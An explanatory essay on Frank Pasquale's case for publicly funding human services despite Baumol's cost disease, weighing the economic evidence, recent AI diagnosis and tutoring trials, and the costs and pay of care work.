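# Frank Pasquale on cost disease, automation and public funding for human services

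## What Baumol's cost disease is and how much it explains

Frank Pasquale is a law professor at Cornell who writes about automation and the professions. He argues that the rising relative cost of health care, education and other human services (work that people do for other people) is a reason to fund them and a poor reason to automate them. Economists' standard explanation for that rise is Baumol's cost disease, and his case depends on what that explanation establishes.

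The cost disease, or Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is the rise in the relative cost of services whose labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grows slowly. Their cost rises because their wages must keep pace with wages elsewhere. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok 2019) calculates the effect for the usual example, a string quartet. Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four players 40 minutes in 1826, or about 2.66 hours of labor, and it took the same in 2010. Over that time the average production wage in the United States rose from $1.14 an hour to $26.44, adjusted for inflation. The players' pay had to rise too, because at $1.14 an hour they would have found other work. The labor in one performance therefore cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, about 23 times as much.

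### The two-sector model

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol 1967) sorts economic activities by the role labor plays in them. In the progressive sector, which includes manufacturing, labor is only a means to the product. Air conditioner buyers don't care how many hours of work it took to make one, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In the stagnant sector, which Baumol called "nonprogressive" in 1967, the labor more or less is the product. Parents judge a school partly by its class sizes, so they don't think a teacher who takes on twice as many pupils has doubled her output. Baumol thought the difference was one of degree, and noted that recordings are a close substitute for live music.

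For simplicity, his model assumes that labor is the only cost and that both sectors pay the same hourly wage, W. An hour of work produces either *a* units of service, where *a* is constant, or *b* units of goods, where *b* grows at a rate *r*. So a unit of service costs W/*a* and a unit of goods costs W/*b*. If wages rise with productivity in the progressive sector, W also grows at *r*. The cost of goods then stays flat, because W and *b* grow at the same rate, while the cost of services grows at *r* without limit. At 2% a year, the rate Baumol used as his example, services cost twice as much after 35 years and goods cost the same.

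The assumption about wages matters less than it seems to, because W cancels out of the ratio of the two unit costs. A unit of service costs *b*/*a* units of goods, whatever the wage.

If people spend fixed shares of their income on goods and services, the output of services falls relative to that of goods. Baumol expected some services to survive only as luxuries or disappear. But if demand holds up, as he thought it would for education, or if governments provide subsidies, workers have to move into services.

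In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 make goods and 40 provide services, and each produces one unit. If productivity in goods doubles and society keeps the two outputs in the same ratio, about 43 workers now make 86 goods, and 57 provide 57 services. The last column of the table shows the result of a second doubling.

| | At the start | Goods productivity doubles | It doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
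| Workers making goods | 60 | 43 | 27 |
| Goods produced | 60 | 86 | 109 |
| Workers providing services | 40 | 57 | 73 |
| Services produced | 40 | 57 | 73 |
| Price of one service, in goods | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Services' share of spending | 40% | 57% | 73% |

After the first doubling, both outputs are up 43%, so society has given up nothing. But services' share of spending has risen from 40% to 57%, and someone who looked only at spending might conclude that services were crowding out everything else.

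Growth does slow in the table, though. The second doubling raises both outputs by only 27%, because fewer people are left in the sector that improves. In Baumol's model, total output grows at *r* times the share of workers still making goods, and that share falls toward zero. Coey's *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) points out that growth can fade in this sense while people become enormously better off, since it fades because goods have become so cheap. Coey adds that the slowdown depends on how willing people are to accept goods in place of services, and that inventors have a strong incentive to change that willingness.

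### Affordable to whom?

Baumol's later optimism rests on the same arithmetic. The first part of his book *The Cost Disease* (2012) is titled "The Survivable Cost Disease". In an article based on the book for the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he credited the key step to the economist Joan Robinson. She had written to him that if productivity rises everywhere, fast in some industries and slowly in others, then everything takes less human labor than it used to, and labor is the real cost. Such a society can have more of everything, including string quartets.

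Baumol calculated that if recent trends continued, health care would take 62% of the average person's income in 2105, up from 15% in 2005. Austin Frakt, who reviewed the book chapter by chapter on the blog The Incidental Economist, explained why this did not alarm him. The same projection makes people eight times richer, so the remaining 38% would buy about three and a half times what people in 2005 spent on everything except health. Extrapolating over a century makes for a weak forecast, but the argument depends only on productivity continuing to grow. Baumol accepted that condition, writing that if productivity stopped growing everywhere, the cost disease would end too, but poverty would be far worse.

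Writers on cost disease often conflate three claims: that the relative cost of services rises, that society can afford the rise, and that the rise is good. The first follows from unequal productivity growth alone. The second also requires total output to grow and the gains to reach whoever pays the bills, either as wages or through taxes and public budgets. The third is a judgment about what the money buys, and it cannot be derived from a model of relative prices. Helland and Tabarrok call the cost disease "a blessing", but they are referring to the cheaper production of everything else. They say services have become costlier without becoming less affordable. Pasquale welcomes the spending itself, which he needs separate reasons to justify.

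The claim about affordability is also weaker for individuals than for society. In the example above everyone earns the same wage, so each worker can afford what society can afford. But in the United States, Helland and Tabarrok show, the real incomes of physicians and nurses tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of barbers and bus drivers barely changed. A bus driver paying out of pocket can therefore buy less of a doctor's time than one could in 1960. Distribution is the first of the remaining worries that Frakt lists from Baumol's own chapter.

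### How much of the rise it explains

Helland and Tabarrok think the Baumol effect best explains rising costs in American education and health care, and that most of the popular alternative explanations fail. Real spending per pupil in elementary and secondary schools rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013, but 17-year-olds' math scores changed little between 1978 and 2012. Real health spending per person rose from $1,185 in 1960 to $10,363 in 2016. Administrative bloat is a poor explanation, because administration's share of spending at public colleges has stayed near 16% since 1980. Malpractice payments are only about 0.12% of health spending. Staff costs did grow, with instructional spending per teacher, nearly all of it pay and benefits, rising 2.6 times.

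They then compared 139 industries between 1987 and 2016. Prices rose more where productivity grew less, and they rose most in industries that combined the slowest productivity growth with the most college-educated workers. A measure of federal regulation, built from the text of the rules, did not predict price increases. Market concentration predicted them only weakly, and only because of two industries, tobacco and petroleum. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists across the economy, but less good evidence about how much of the price increase in any one sector it explains. *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026) reports some signs of the same pattern there, chiefly in the prices of low-productivity sectors.

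They also argue that Americans have bought more of these services as prices rose, with more teachers per pupil and more than twice as many physicians per head as in 1960. Waste or red tape would have led people to buy less, whereas the Baumol effect comes with rising incomes, which let people buy more. This argument counts against waste and red tape but not against subsidy, which, as a post on Econlib observes, raises both price and quantity.

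Bryan Caplan, Tabarrok's colleague at George Mason University, begins his reply on Econlib with subsidies. He accepts their facts but rejects their interpretation. Government spends enormous sums on schools and medicine, and Caplan thinks prices could easily fall by half or more if customers paid the full cost themselves. He also argues that regulation can push prices up without increasing. A rent cap set well above market rents in 1960 would have no effect at first, but the same cap would cause a shortage decades later, once market rents had risen past it. Similarly, he argues, a fixed rule that teachers must hold degrees, or that nurses may not sell medical services directly, does more damage as skilled labor gets more expensive. He doubts that the Baumol effect accounts for even half of the price increase in education and health care.

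Caplan's "half" is a hunch, and he gives no estimate to support it. Some of what he describes would also raise prices once, not year after year. Tabarrok answered that if regulation were the cause, prices should have risen most in the industries where regulation increased most, and they did not. That doesn't address the rent-cap argument, which concerns rules that stay the same. A rejoinder on Econlib proposed testing government funding instead, and predicted that it would track prices if the test weighted industries by size. It probably would, but the result would depend heavily on two very large sectors, the same two that are in dispute.

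The evidence from services that governments do not subsidize is mixed. The price of plastic surgery, which patients mostly pay for themselves, rose 32% while consumer prices rose 47%, according to the Econlib post. But veterinary prices have risen even faster than those of human medicine. The economist Arnold Kling, who disagrees with Helland and Tabarrok, lists this in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered* as evidence against his own view that governments subsidize demand and restrict supply.

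Kling's better argument is about wages. A pure Baumol effect should raise pay in every occupation with slow productivity growth, including barbers and waiters, but it has not. It also cannot make the price of services rise faster than wages, as he says has happened in health care and education. This follows from the 1967 model, in which the cost of a service is W/*a* and rises exactly as fast as the wage, W. In Helland and Tabarrok's figures, average real incomes rose by about half after 1960, while physicians' incomes tripled. Keeping pace with the average therefore explains a factor of 1.5, and the remaining factor of two is physicians' gain relative to the average. Helland and Tabarrok attribute that gain to the rising value of skilled labor throughout the economy, which fits the doubling of lawyers' incomes. Kling replies that this adds a second theory to Baumol's, and that licensing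 and subsidy help to create the premium on skill.

The cause of rising costs matters to the claim that society can afford them. When nurses cost more because other work has become more productive, that productivity can pay for them. Doctors can also cost more because their profession limits entry, which lets them collect extra income from patients. A country could reduce that expense without losing any care.

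Newer estimates of the Baumol effect, all for health care, are smaller than Helland and Tabarrok's. In a 2026 article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bending the Curve of Health Care Costs at Last* (2026), Sheila Smith and Joseph Newhouse attribute 43% of the growth in US health spending from 1970 to 2019 to rising income and 35% to medical technology. The Baumol effect can therefore explain at most part of the remaining fifth or so, which also includes aging and more generous insurance. This upper limit is less certain than it looks. In an earlier version of the study, *Health Care Spending Growth Has Slowed* (2022), Smith, Newhouse and Cuckler attributed to technology whatever growth their other factors did not explain. For the years before 1996, they also had to reconstruct medical prices from assumptions about productivity.

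Lerch, Colombier and Brändle (2025), in *Determinants of Healthcare Expenditure*, studied a longer series, Swiss health spending from 1960 to 2022, and found that income growth explains roughly half of the increase. Their measure of the Baumol effect had no statistically significant relation to total spending in the main estimates, though it did in one variant that controlled for education. The relation was clearer for public spending, probably because Swiss public budgets pay for much of long-term care, the most labor-intensive part of the system. Their measure is crude, since it compares wages with productivity across the whole economy, and it may understate the effect. Still, the result contrasts with earlier work by Colombier, which Helland and Tabarrok had cited among the studies that found the Baumol effect usually mattered more than income.

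American health care has recently more or less stopped behaving as the theory predicts. *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?* (Cutler and Klarnet, 2026) reports that health spending rose only from 17.2% of GDP in 2010 to 18.0% in 2024, when official forecasts had implied 21.2%. Medical prices, which used to rise one or two percentage points a year faster than general inflation, slowed to about the general rate. Cutler and Klarnet name the cost disease among the theories that make this surprising. They attribute part of the change to new technology that saves money, such as drugs that prevent emergencies and operations with fewer complications. Helland and Tabarrok could answer that the Baumol effect weakens whenever productivity growth slows elsewhere in the economy, as they say it did after 1970, but that would not explain the savings within medicine.

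The pause may not last. Spending growth picked up again in 2023 and 2024, and CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* reports government projections that health care will reach 20.6% of GDP in 2034, with medical prices again rising faster than other prices for the rest of this decade. But spending in 2024 was 15% below what the same government agency's 2010 forecast had implied. Education fits Baumol's model better than medicine does, because classroom teachers work much as they did in 1950 and education has had no comparable run of cost-saving inventions.

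## Pasquale's argument that human services are worth their rising cost

Pasquale wrote about health budgets before he wrote about the cost disease. In *The Hidden Costs of Health Care Cost-Cutting*, Pasquale (2014) attacked the consensus among American policymakers that health spending must come down, without using Baumol's theory. He argued that no particular share of GDP is the right one to spend on health, and that forecasts of ruin have a poor record. Official projections in 1970 had the hospital fund of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, running out by 1972, and those in 1998 had it running out in 2008. He saw nothing alarming in health care's workforce growing by 20% or 30% over a century, since farming had lost most of its workers within decades.

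Pasquale (2018) used the economists' term "cost disease" in a TEDx talk, *From Cost Disease To Cost Cure*. He suggested that as automation spreads, people might see human services as a boon to the economy rather than a drain on it. His 2020 book, *New Laws of Robotics*, takes up the subject in its seventh chapter, *Rethinking the Political Economy of Automation*. University of Notre Dame slides on the book describe the cost disease there as a growing pressure to replace expensive service workers with robots and AI.

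Pasquale offers four reasons not to give in to that pressure: manufacturing is less productive than it looks, money saved on services would go to worse uses, cutting services would shrink the economy, and the work will still need people.

### Uncounted harm and unpaid care

In a 2020 podcast interview, Money on the Left's *New Laws of Robotics with Frank Pasquale*, Pasquale complained that economists treat health and education as the worst sectors because they are stagnant. He argued that the productive sectors are so productive partly because they create massive externalities such as pollution, whose costs to people outside a transaction are missing from its price. He credited this point to Baumol's 2012 work.

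Baumol wrote in Policy Options that progress makes weapons, cars and polluting goods cheaper and therefore more common, and that the resulting terrorism and climate change threaten people more than hospital bills do. He treated the productivity gains as real and the harm as their result, whereas Pasquale, in paraphrasing him, treats some of the gains as an accounting error.

The paraphrase is defensible as economics, but it barely affects the cost disease, which depends on growth rates. Suppose that every factory product does harm worth 20% of its price. Counting the harm makes manufacturing a fifth less productive every year, so its productivity grows as fast as before. The gap in productivity growth between manufacturing and services would narrow only if the harm grew relative to the value of output. Climate damage may grow that way, but it wouldn't plausibly explain why televisions are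 cheap. The usual remedy for unpriced pollution is a tax, which would make services cheaper relative to goods but wouldn't show that society should buy more of them.

The 2014 article has a better argument about accounting. It cites a RAND study that put the opportunity cost of informal elder care, meaning what relatives give up to provide it, at $522 billion a year. If families hired professionals instead, "health care costs" would rise, but Pasquale argues that the country could be better off, especially women, who do most of the unpaid work. Some of the rise in service spending comes from paying for work that used to be done at home and wasn't counted. This is a good reason to distrust the spending total, though it applies much more to home care and childcare than to surgery.

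### Where the savings would go

Victor Fuchs, a leading American health economist, made the standard case for cutting health spending in a 2014 column for the New York Times. Americans spent more than 17% of GDP on health, while other rich democracies spent about 11%, a difference of roughly $1 trillion a year. With $100 billion of that, Fuchs wrote, the country could raise spending on roads, bridges and other infrastructure by half and still have $900 billion for things like teachers' pay, renewable energy and apprenticeships.

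Pasquale objects that Fuchs names no mechanism for moving money saved on hospitals into bridges. States that save on Medicaid, the public insurance for the poor, may use the savings for tax cuts that go mostly to the top tenth of families, while the median family gets enough for an extra pizza a week. The federal surplus of the late 1990s went to tax cuts and the war in Iraq. Private employers who save on insurance would probably keep the money, because in a time of "mass un- and underemployment" their workers can't bargain for it. It would then go to shareholders, and a tenth of Americans owned about 85% of financial wealth.

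The point about employers is the shakiest of these. Economists generally think that workers pay for employer insurance through lower wages. The Yale economist Zack Cooper goes further, arguing in Chicago Booth's *Is Healthcare Making Capitalism Sick?* that the American system has become one of the leading drivers of income inequality. If expensive insurance holds wages down, cheaper insurance should let them rise. Pasquale's point requires employers to pass on the increases but keep the savings. That is plausible for a while when jobs are scarce, but he tied the claim to the job market of 2014. Chappe notes in *A World Ruled by Persons, Not Machines*, a review of Pasquale's book, that unemployment had fallen to 3.5%, a 50-year low, before the pandemic. Chappe adds that work was more precarious than that figure suggests, so workers' bargaining power may not have recovered as much as the unemployment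 rate did.

Fuchs's list has another weakness, which helps Pasquale. Jones (2014) points out in *Don't Confuse Money Flows With Real Resources* that although Americans spend more on medicine than other countries, they use fewer doctors, nurses and hospital beds. Building bridges takes workers and steel, and paying surgeons less frees up neither. Copying other countries would move more people into health care. This fits Pasquale's own view that high prices, not heavy use, make American care expensive. Lower prices would still let patients and taxpayers keep money that now goes to drug companies and hospital chains.

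In the article, Pasquale also argues against Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen predicted a rich top 10% or 15% and a large class with far less than the median household has today. He expected little redistribution because he thought voters were too passive and the wealthy too influential. He therefore urged policymakers to make health care and education cheaper, so that a poorer middle class could keep some access to them.

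Pasquale answers that the money exists, since the top 1% had been collecting more than 90% of economic gains for years. He also thinks the rich themselves need mass medicine, because infections spread from people who go without treatment and drug companies develop and make medicines only if many people can buy them. This argument is strong for vaccines and antibiotics but weak for dementia care, since dementia isn't contagious and caring for people who have it doesn't depend on a major invention.

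The American Conservative's *Time To Stop Worrying And Learn To Love Baumol's Cost Disease?* expresses doubt about redistribution, as Cowen does. It argues that people with above-average incomes are unlikely to give up 50 or 60 cents of every dollar so that everyone gets equally good care and schooling. They will instead press for a cheaper basic guarantee, which will get worse over time unless the services become more productive.

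Pasquale's replies to Fuchs and Cowen are in tension. He tells Fuchs that the wealthy are powerful enough to capture whatever the country saves on health, but his reply to Cowen expects them to give up enough to pay for everyone's care. The two replies are compatible if an existing budget is easier to defend than a new one is to win, because cutting health spending in the hope of putting the money to better use would then be unwise. But that argument only supports maintaining health spending and doesn't show that it should keep rising.

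### Spending as wages

Spending on services also pays the people who provide them. Flower (2014), in *Health care at half the cost*, thinks the United States could have better care for half the money, but warns that halving the cost would also halve health care jobs and eliminate 9% of the economy. Pasquale similarly points out that health care was one of the few sectors that kept hiring through the last recession, and that when a local hospital closes, the unemployment devastates the area.

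In the Money on the Left interview, Pasquale generalizes this argument using the paradox of thrift, Keynes's point that if everyone cuts spending at once, incomes fall and the economy can end up poorer. He argues that health and education make up so much of the economy that trying to cut their costs could start a downward economic spiral.

The paradox occurs only when workers are idle and the central bank can't make up for the lost spending. Both conditions were close to holding when Pasquale wrote in 2014 and late 2020. Unemployment was above its pre-crisis level both times, and the Federal Reserve had little room to cut its interest rate, which was already near zero.

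The argument mostly fails at full employment. If patients and governments spend less on hospitals, they have more to spend on other things, and other employers are looking for staff. Nurses' wages are then a cost to society, because each nurse could be doing something else that people want. The move out of nursing may still be slow and painful, particularly in a town with one hospital, which is a reason to cut spending gradually. Demand could also fall if the savings went to rich shareholders who don't spend them, so this premise depends on the one about who gets the money.

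The argument from the paradox of thrift also supports spending that Pasquale wants to reduce. In the same interview, he calls for less investment in the military, policing and private finance, but soldiers, police officers and bond traders spend their wages too. He needs to show that care is worth more than those things, which the paradox of thrift does not do.

### What AI can do in medicine and teaching

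The first of Pasquale's four new laws of robotics answers the objection that care, even if it is worth paying for, might not need people. The laws are modeled on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules for robots but address the people who build them. Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws* gives the first as "Robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them". A technology complements workers if it makes their labor more valuable, and substitutes for them if it does the work in their place. An early version of the law appears in Pasquale's *To Replace or Respect*, a book review in which he welcomes robotic meat-cutters but is wary of robot day care. At a book talk described in Brooklyn Law School's *In New Book, Professor Frank Pasquale sets the New Laws of Robotics* (2020), he said governments could enforce the first law through the rules on liability, contracts,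 licensing and insurance reimbursement.

He defends the law with two independent claims, one factual and one about value. The factual claim is that machines can't do the job. He told Money on the Left that health care and education will need humans "indefinitely". In another 2020 interview, Pasquale and Vaheesan's *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, he said that no robot or AI came anywhere near the competence of the median teacher.

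That was true of the chatbots of 2020, but parts of the factual claim are no longer true. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that the company had just published in Science. Its AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, it reported scores of 80% and 47%. The study covers only part of a doctor's work, since simulated patients don't need to be examined or calmed down. But diagnosis takes the longest training, and Pasquale can no longer defend human diagnosis on the ground that machines are worse at it.

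Breast cancer screening looks more like the partnership he wants. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The system complemented the radiologist who read the scan but also replaced much of a second radiologist's work. Pasquale's law is ambiguous here. The system complies if the law protects each professional's judgment, but if the law protects the number of jobs, compliance depends on whether hospitals use the freed hours to screen more women.

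Trials of AI tutoring have had mixed results, and the design of the tutor seems to explain much of the difference. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to learn a topic from an AI tutor at home or in a well-taught class, then swapped the groups for the next topic. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the instructors had written the tutor's instructions and supplied it with worked solutions.

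Without that kind of preparation, AI can do harm. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students either an ordinary chatbot, a version with teacher-designed hints, or no AI for math practice. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but once the researchers took it away, its users did 17% worse on the exam than students who had never had it. The version with hints largely avoided the damage.

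A smaller trial tested a close version of Pasquale's proposal that teachers stand between students and AI, as doctors stand between patients and prescription drugs. Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi had an AI draft messages to 165 secondary school students, and human tutors checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved about 76% of the drafts with little or no editing. Students whose tutors worked this way then solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for students with human tutors alone. The trial was exploratory and the gain was modest. The high approval rate also poses a problem for Pasquale, because it may lead schools to question whether they need as many tutors.

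So a well-designed AI is at least as good as most teachers at explaining a defined topic to one student. The trials don't cover the rest of the job, such as keeping thirty children working for a year or noticing that one of them has stopped eating lunch. Pasquale and Vaheesan's interview emphasizes this kind of knowledge, since teachers know their students personally and a distant software company may not.

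### Whether human time is the service

The claim about value is that human contact is part of what patients and students receive, so a machine that achieved the same results would still provide less. This claim is more secure than the other because better AI can't refute it, but it is also harder to test.

Phenomenal World's *Supply-Side Healthcare?* (2024), an essay by an intensive care physician, makes the strongest version of this argument for medicine. It argues that time is "the essence of care" and that a shorter visit is a worse one. Hospitals have bought enormous amounts of technology over the past fifty years, yet the number of nurses per inpatient day has doubled, partly because patients are sicker. The time the average physician spends with patients each year has hardly changed since 1979.

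On The Incidental Economist, Frakt objects that patients may be buying years of life rather than operations or visits. By that measure, a pill that replaces an operation is a gain in productivity. The Phenomenal World essay supplies a good example in tuberculosis. In 1946 the United States had 412 tuberculosis hospitals with 36,000 staff. Now patients take pills at home for some months, and no such hospitals are left. The essay replies that savings like these don't accumulate across medicine, because people who survive one disease live to need care for another. That is a good answer about total spending, but it concedes Frakt's point about value, since tuberculosis patients were much better off even though they lost thousands of attentive nurses.

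Human time therefore seems to be the point of some services and only a means of providing others. It matters a great deal in nursing a dying patient or teaching a six-year-old, and very little in reading a scan. Pasquale partly accepts this distinction. He tells Money on the Left that societies may reasonably differ over whether to automate hotels, but he thinks the case for keeping people is easy to make in health and education. However, he is comparing whole sectors, and health and education each include tasks of both kinds.

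A law that keeps professionals in charge can also harm patients who can't get an appointment, because their only alternative to an AI doctor may be no doctor. In the same interview, Pasquale defends occupational licensing partly as a way for workers to maintain wages after unions declined, but higher wages make the services hard to afford. He would have the state pay, which would help patients but would not reduce the expense.

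### Does AI cure the cost disease or move it?

Investors hope for the opposite. The venture capital firm a16z argues that AI can cure the cost disease in health care by turning services into goods that companies can produce on an industrial scale.

Baumol's 2012 book gives a less hopeful account of mixed services, in which some inputs get cheaper and others don't. On The Incidental Economist, Frakt described his own research as an example. As computing got cheaper, he needed fewer hours of help from clerks and programmers to do the same work. Such substitution eases cost disease until there are no hours left to replace.

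Suppose a course of treatment takes ten hours of professional time, and AI takes over six of them at almost no cost. The price falls by 60%. But the other four hours get more expensive as wages rise. If wages rise 2% a year relative to the price of goods, the treatment is back at its old price after about 46 years. Patients benefit from decades of cheaper treatment, but by then the price is rising as fast as before, because nearly all of the cost is human time.

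Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the automated ones become cheap and take up a small share of spending, and growth depends on whatever is essential and still hard to improve. On that view, AI moves the cost disease to the tasks people still do. Pasquale's prediction that care will absorb a growing share of income would hold if people remain necessary for some of that care.

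Restrepo drops that condition in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) and assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. The economy eventually automates every task that would hold back growth, though people may keep some of the others. Wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. That would end the cost disease, because wages would no longer keep pace with the rest of the economy. Society as a whole could then easily afford human teachers, but people who live on wages would receive a vanishing share of what it produces.

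Neither model settles whether hospitals and schools will continue to need people. The trials above suggest that the share of the work that requires people is shrinking faster than Pasquale expected in 2020. Increasingly, the remaining work is work that people prefer other people to do, and that preference could persist even in the economy Restrepo models.

### The spending Pasquale does not defend

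Pasquale's argument doesn't justify what the United States now spends on health, and he doesn't claim that it does. His 2014 article cites an Institute of Medicine estimate that $750 billion of the country's $2.6 trillion in health spending was unnecessary. Columbia Business School's *1 trillion idea* reports estimates that about a third of health spending goes to treatments and tests that don't help the patient. Americans spent $8,508 each on health in 2011 and Canadians $4,522, but Pasquale found no demonstrably better results in the United States. He also cites a study that attributed 91% of the cost increases since 2000 to prices and administration rather than demand or aging. The cancer drug Zaltrap, for example, went on sale at twice the price of an older drug that was about as good.

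Pasquale resists the usual conclusion because waste is hard to identify and cuts often miss it. The same system that overpays for Zaltrap underpays home health aides and neglects research on antibiotics. He would move money from such overpayments to the aides and the research, and says that cost-cutters with a plan to do so would deserve their influence. His position is therefore narrower than the phrase "cost cure" suggests, because it supports a higher health budget that pays for more nurses but not one that pays for a more expensive Zaltrap.

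## Public investment in care and education, and how to pay for it

In the Money on the Left interview, Pasquale proposed that Congress follow the Affordable Care Act of 2010 with a "quality health care act". It would provide insurance for long-term care, the help with washing, dressing and eating that an old or disabled person may need for years. People who look after relatives could choose to be paid for doing so or to have a professional come in. Pasquale had cared for both of his parents near the end of their lives, and he said "It was work", rejecting the idea that it was simply noble.

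In his interview with Vaheesan, Pasquale says he would also fund universal college education, targeted job training and efforts to professionalize home health care. He would fund AI that helps people in these fields too, such as software that finds cancers earlier on scans.

Besides cutting the military, policing and private finance, Pasquale would spend less on a broad class of software for "ranking, rating, sorting, and punishing people". His examples include police robots and credit scores based on social media profiles. His reason is his third law of robotics, that AI should not intensify zero-sum arms races. When two trading firms each pay to be a few milliseconds faster, their spending cancels out and the public gains nothing. This gives a reason to prefer some kinds of spending to others, which the paradox of thrift does not. The argument works better for trading, where a regulator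 can end the race by changing how exchanges treat simultaneous orders, than for armies, where a country that stops alone may lose.

The savings may also be smaller than Pasquale thinks. He contrasts a high-speed trading cable between New York and Chicago with a rail tunnel into New York that New Jersey's governor canceled. He says the cable cost $300 billion, but it cost about $300 million, while the tunnel would have cost at least $8.7 billion. Most of the money he wants to move is in the military budget, which is about 3% of GDP.

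### Why he calls it industrial policy

Industrial policy means a government steering investment toward industries it has chosen. Pasquale embraces the term because he thinks private investors go wherever profits come fastest. A venture capitalist might choose between AI that reads medical scans and AI that tracks employees' eye movements. The scan-reading AI faces stricter privacy laws, buyers scattered across hundreds of offices, rigorous testing and insurers who may refuse to pay. Pasquale wants to keep the privacy laws and protections for research subjects, so public money has to make up for the disadvantage. Microsoft and Google have since invested in medical and tutoring AI anyway, so the case for subsidizing it is weaker than it was in 2020.

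American industrial policy has mostly favored goods over services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Industrial Policy Still Do Big Things?* describes how the Biden administration gave domestic manufacturers priority in public purchasing and started many hundreds of billions of dollars of investment under laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and clean energy. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, is closer to Pasquale's version of industrial policy. It proposes more jobs in care and education, direct support for caregivers, and a shift in taxes toward capital.

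### What unpaid care costs

The RAND figure in Pasquale's 2014 article, $522 billion a year, comes from Chari, Engberg and colleagues' *Valuing the Care We Provide Our Elders* (2015). They used the American Time Use Survey, a government survey that in 2011 began recording the time people spend helping elderly relatives and friends. The total was over 30 billion hours a year. They priced each hour at what the caregiver could have earned, using an hourly wage for people with jobs and an estimate based on age, education and gender for people without. For the same hours, unskilled workers paid the minimum wage would have cost $221 billion and skilled nursing $642 billion.

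The arithmetic supports Pasquale's claim that the country could gain by paying for this care, if it hired a mix of skilled and unskilled workers. An hour of family care cost about $17, compared with $7.25 for a minimum-wage worker and about $21 for a nurse. Paid care therefore costs less than family care as long as nurses provide less than about 70% of the hours.

But Pasquale wants trained and better-paid aides, not minimum-wage ones. The $17 is between $23 and $24 at 2024 prices. The median home care worker earned $16.77 an hour that year, according to *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), an annual report from the research and advocacy group PHI. That leaves room for a sizable raise before replacement costs more than it saves, though payroll taxes and agencies' overheads would use up some of it.

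No one would receive the $522 billion if the state took over. Some of the hours belong to retired people who would not have earned anything in that time. The sum is not a saving to the government either, because a public program would shift the cost from families to the public budget and recover only part of it, through taxes on what caregivers went on to earn. *Work Related Opportunity Costs of Providing Unpaid Family Care* (2024) notes that such estimates vary widely depending on who counts as a caregiver and how researchers value the time. Counting hours can also understate the burden. A later RAND study set out to measure how caregiving breaks up people's days and makes them unpredictable.

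Chari and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than Pasquale. They favored paying relatives, because that costs society less than skilled nursing, and pointed to a Medicaid program that gives elderly people a budget for their own care. In a 2014 interview, *Informal Elder Care By Family and Friends Worth Billions*, Chari warned that this assumes pay would not change the amount or quality of care relatives give.

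### Jobs in care and jobs in construction

Governments that want to create jobs in a recession usually pay for building projects. De Henau and Himmelweit (2020), in *Stimulating OECD economies post-Covid by investing in care*, calculated how many jobs governments would create by spending the same money on childcare and long-term care. They used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to add up the jobs in care itself, the jobs at its suppliers, and the jobs created when all of these workers spend their pay.

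Care spending creates more jobs than the same spending on construction partly because care workers are badly paid. In the United States, employing a care worker cost 44% as much as employing a construction worker. De Henau and Himmelweit therefore repeated the calculation with care wages raised to construction levels. The table gives the number of jobs from care spending for each job from the same spending on construction.

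| | Current wages | Matched wages | Matched wages, women | Matched wages, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| European Union (28 countries) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The matched figures for Europe also correct for shorter working hours in care, but the American data did not allow this.

So care still creates more jobs when it pays properly, although men get fewer of them. Most of the remaining advantage comes from care using a lot of labor and few materials, which is also why it suffers from cost disease. Using so much labor is a benefit in a recession but, like nurses' wages, an expense at full employment. The model can't show this difference because it holds prices and wages fixed and assumes employers can always find staff.

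De Henau and Himmelweit also estimated that the American employment rate would rise by six percentage points if the United States matched Sweden, which spends the most on care of the countries they studied and pays its care workers 86% of the average wage. In a year of low unemployment such as 2019 or 2023, there would be more new workers than people looking for work, so many of the recruits would have to come from outside the labor force, including some who now look after relatives unpaid.

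### Home care pay and Medicaid

American home care is far from the profession Pasquale has in mind. PHI counts nearly 3.2 million home care workers in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2014. Their median wage rose by $3.70 after inflation over the decade, but 46% work part time. Direct care workers overall, including nursing home staff, earn a median of just under $26,000 a year, and about half rely on public assistance. In every state they earn less than workers in other jobs with similar or lower entry requirements, which helps explain why employers struggle to recruit and keep them.

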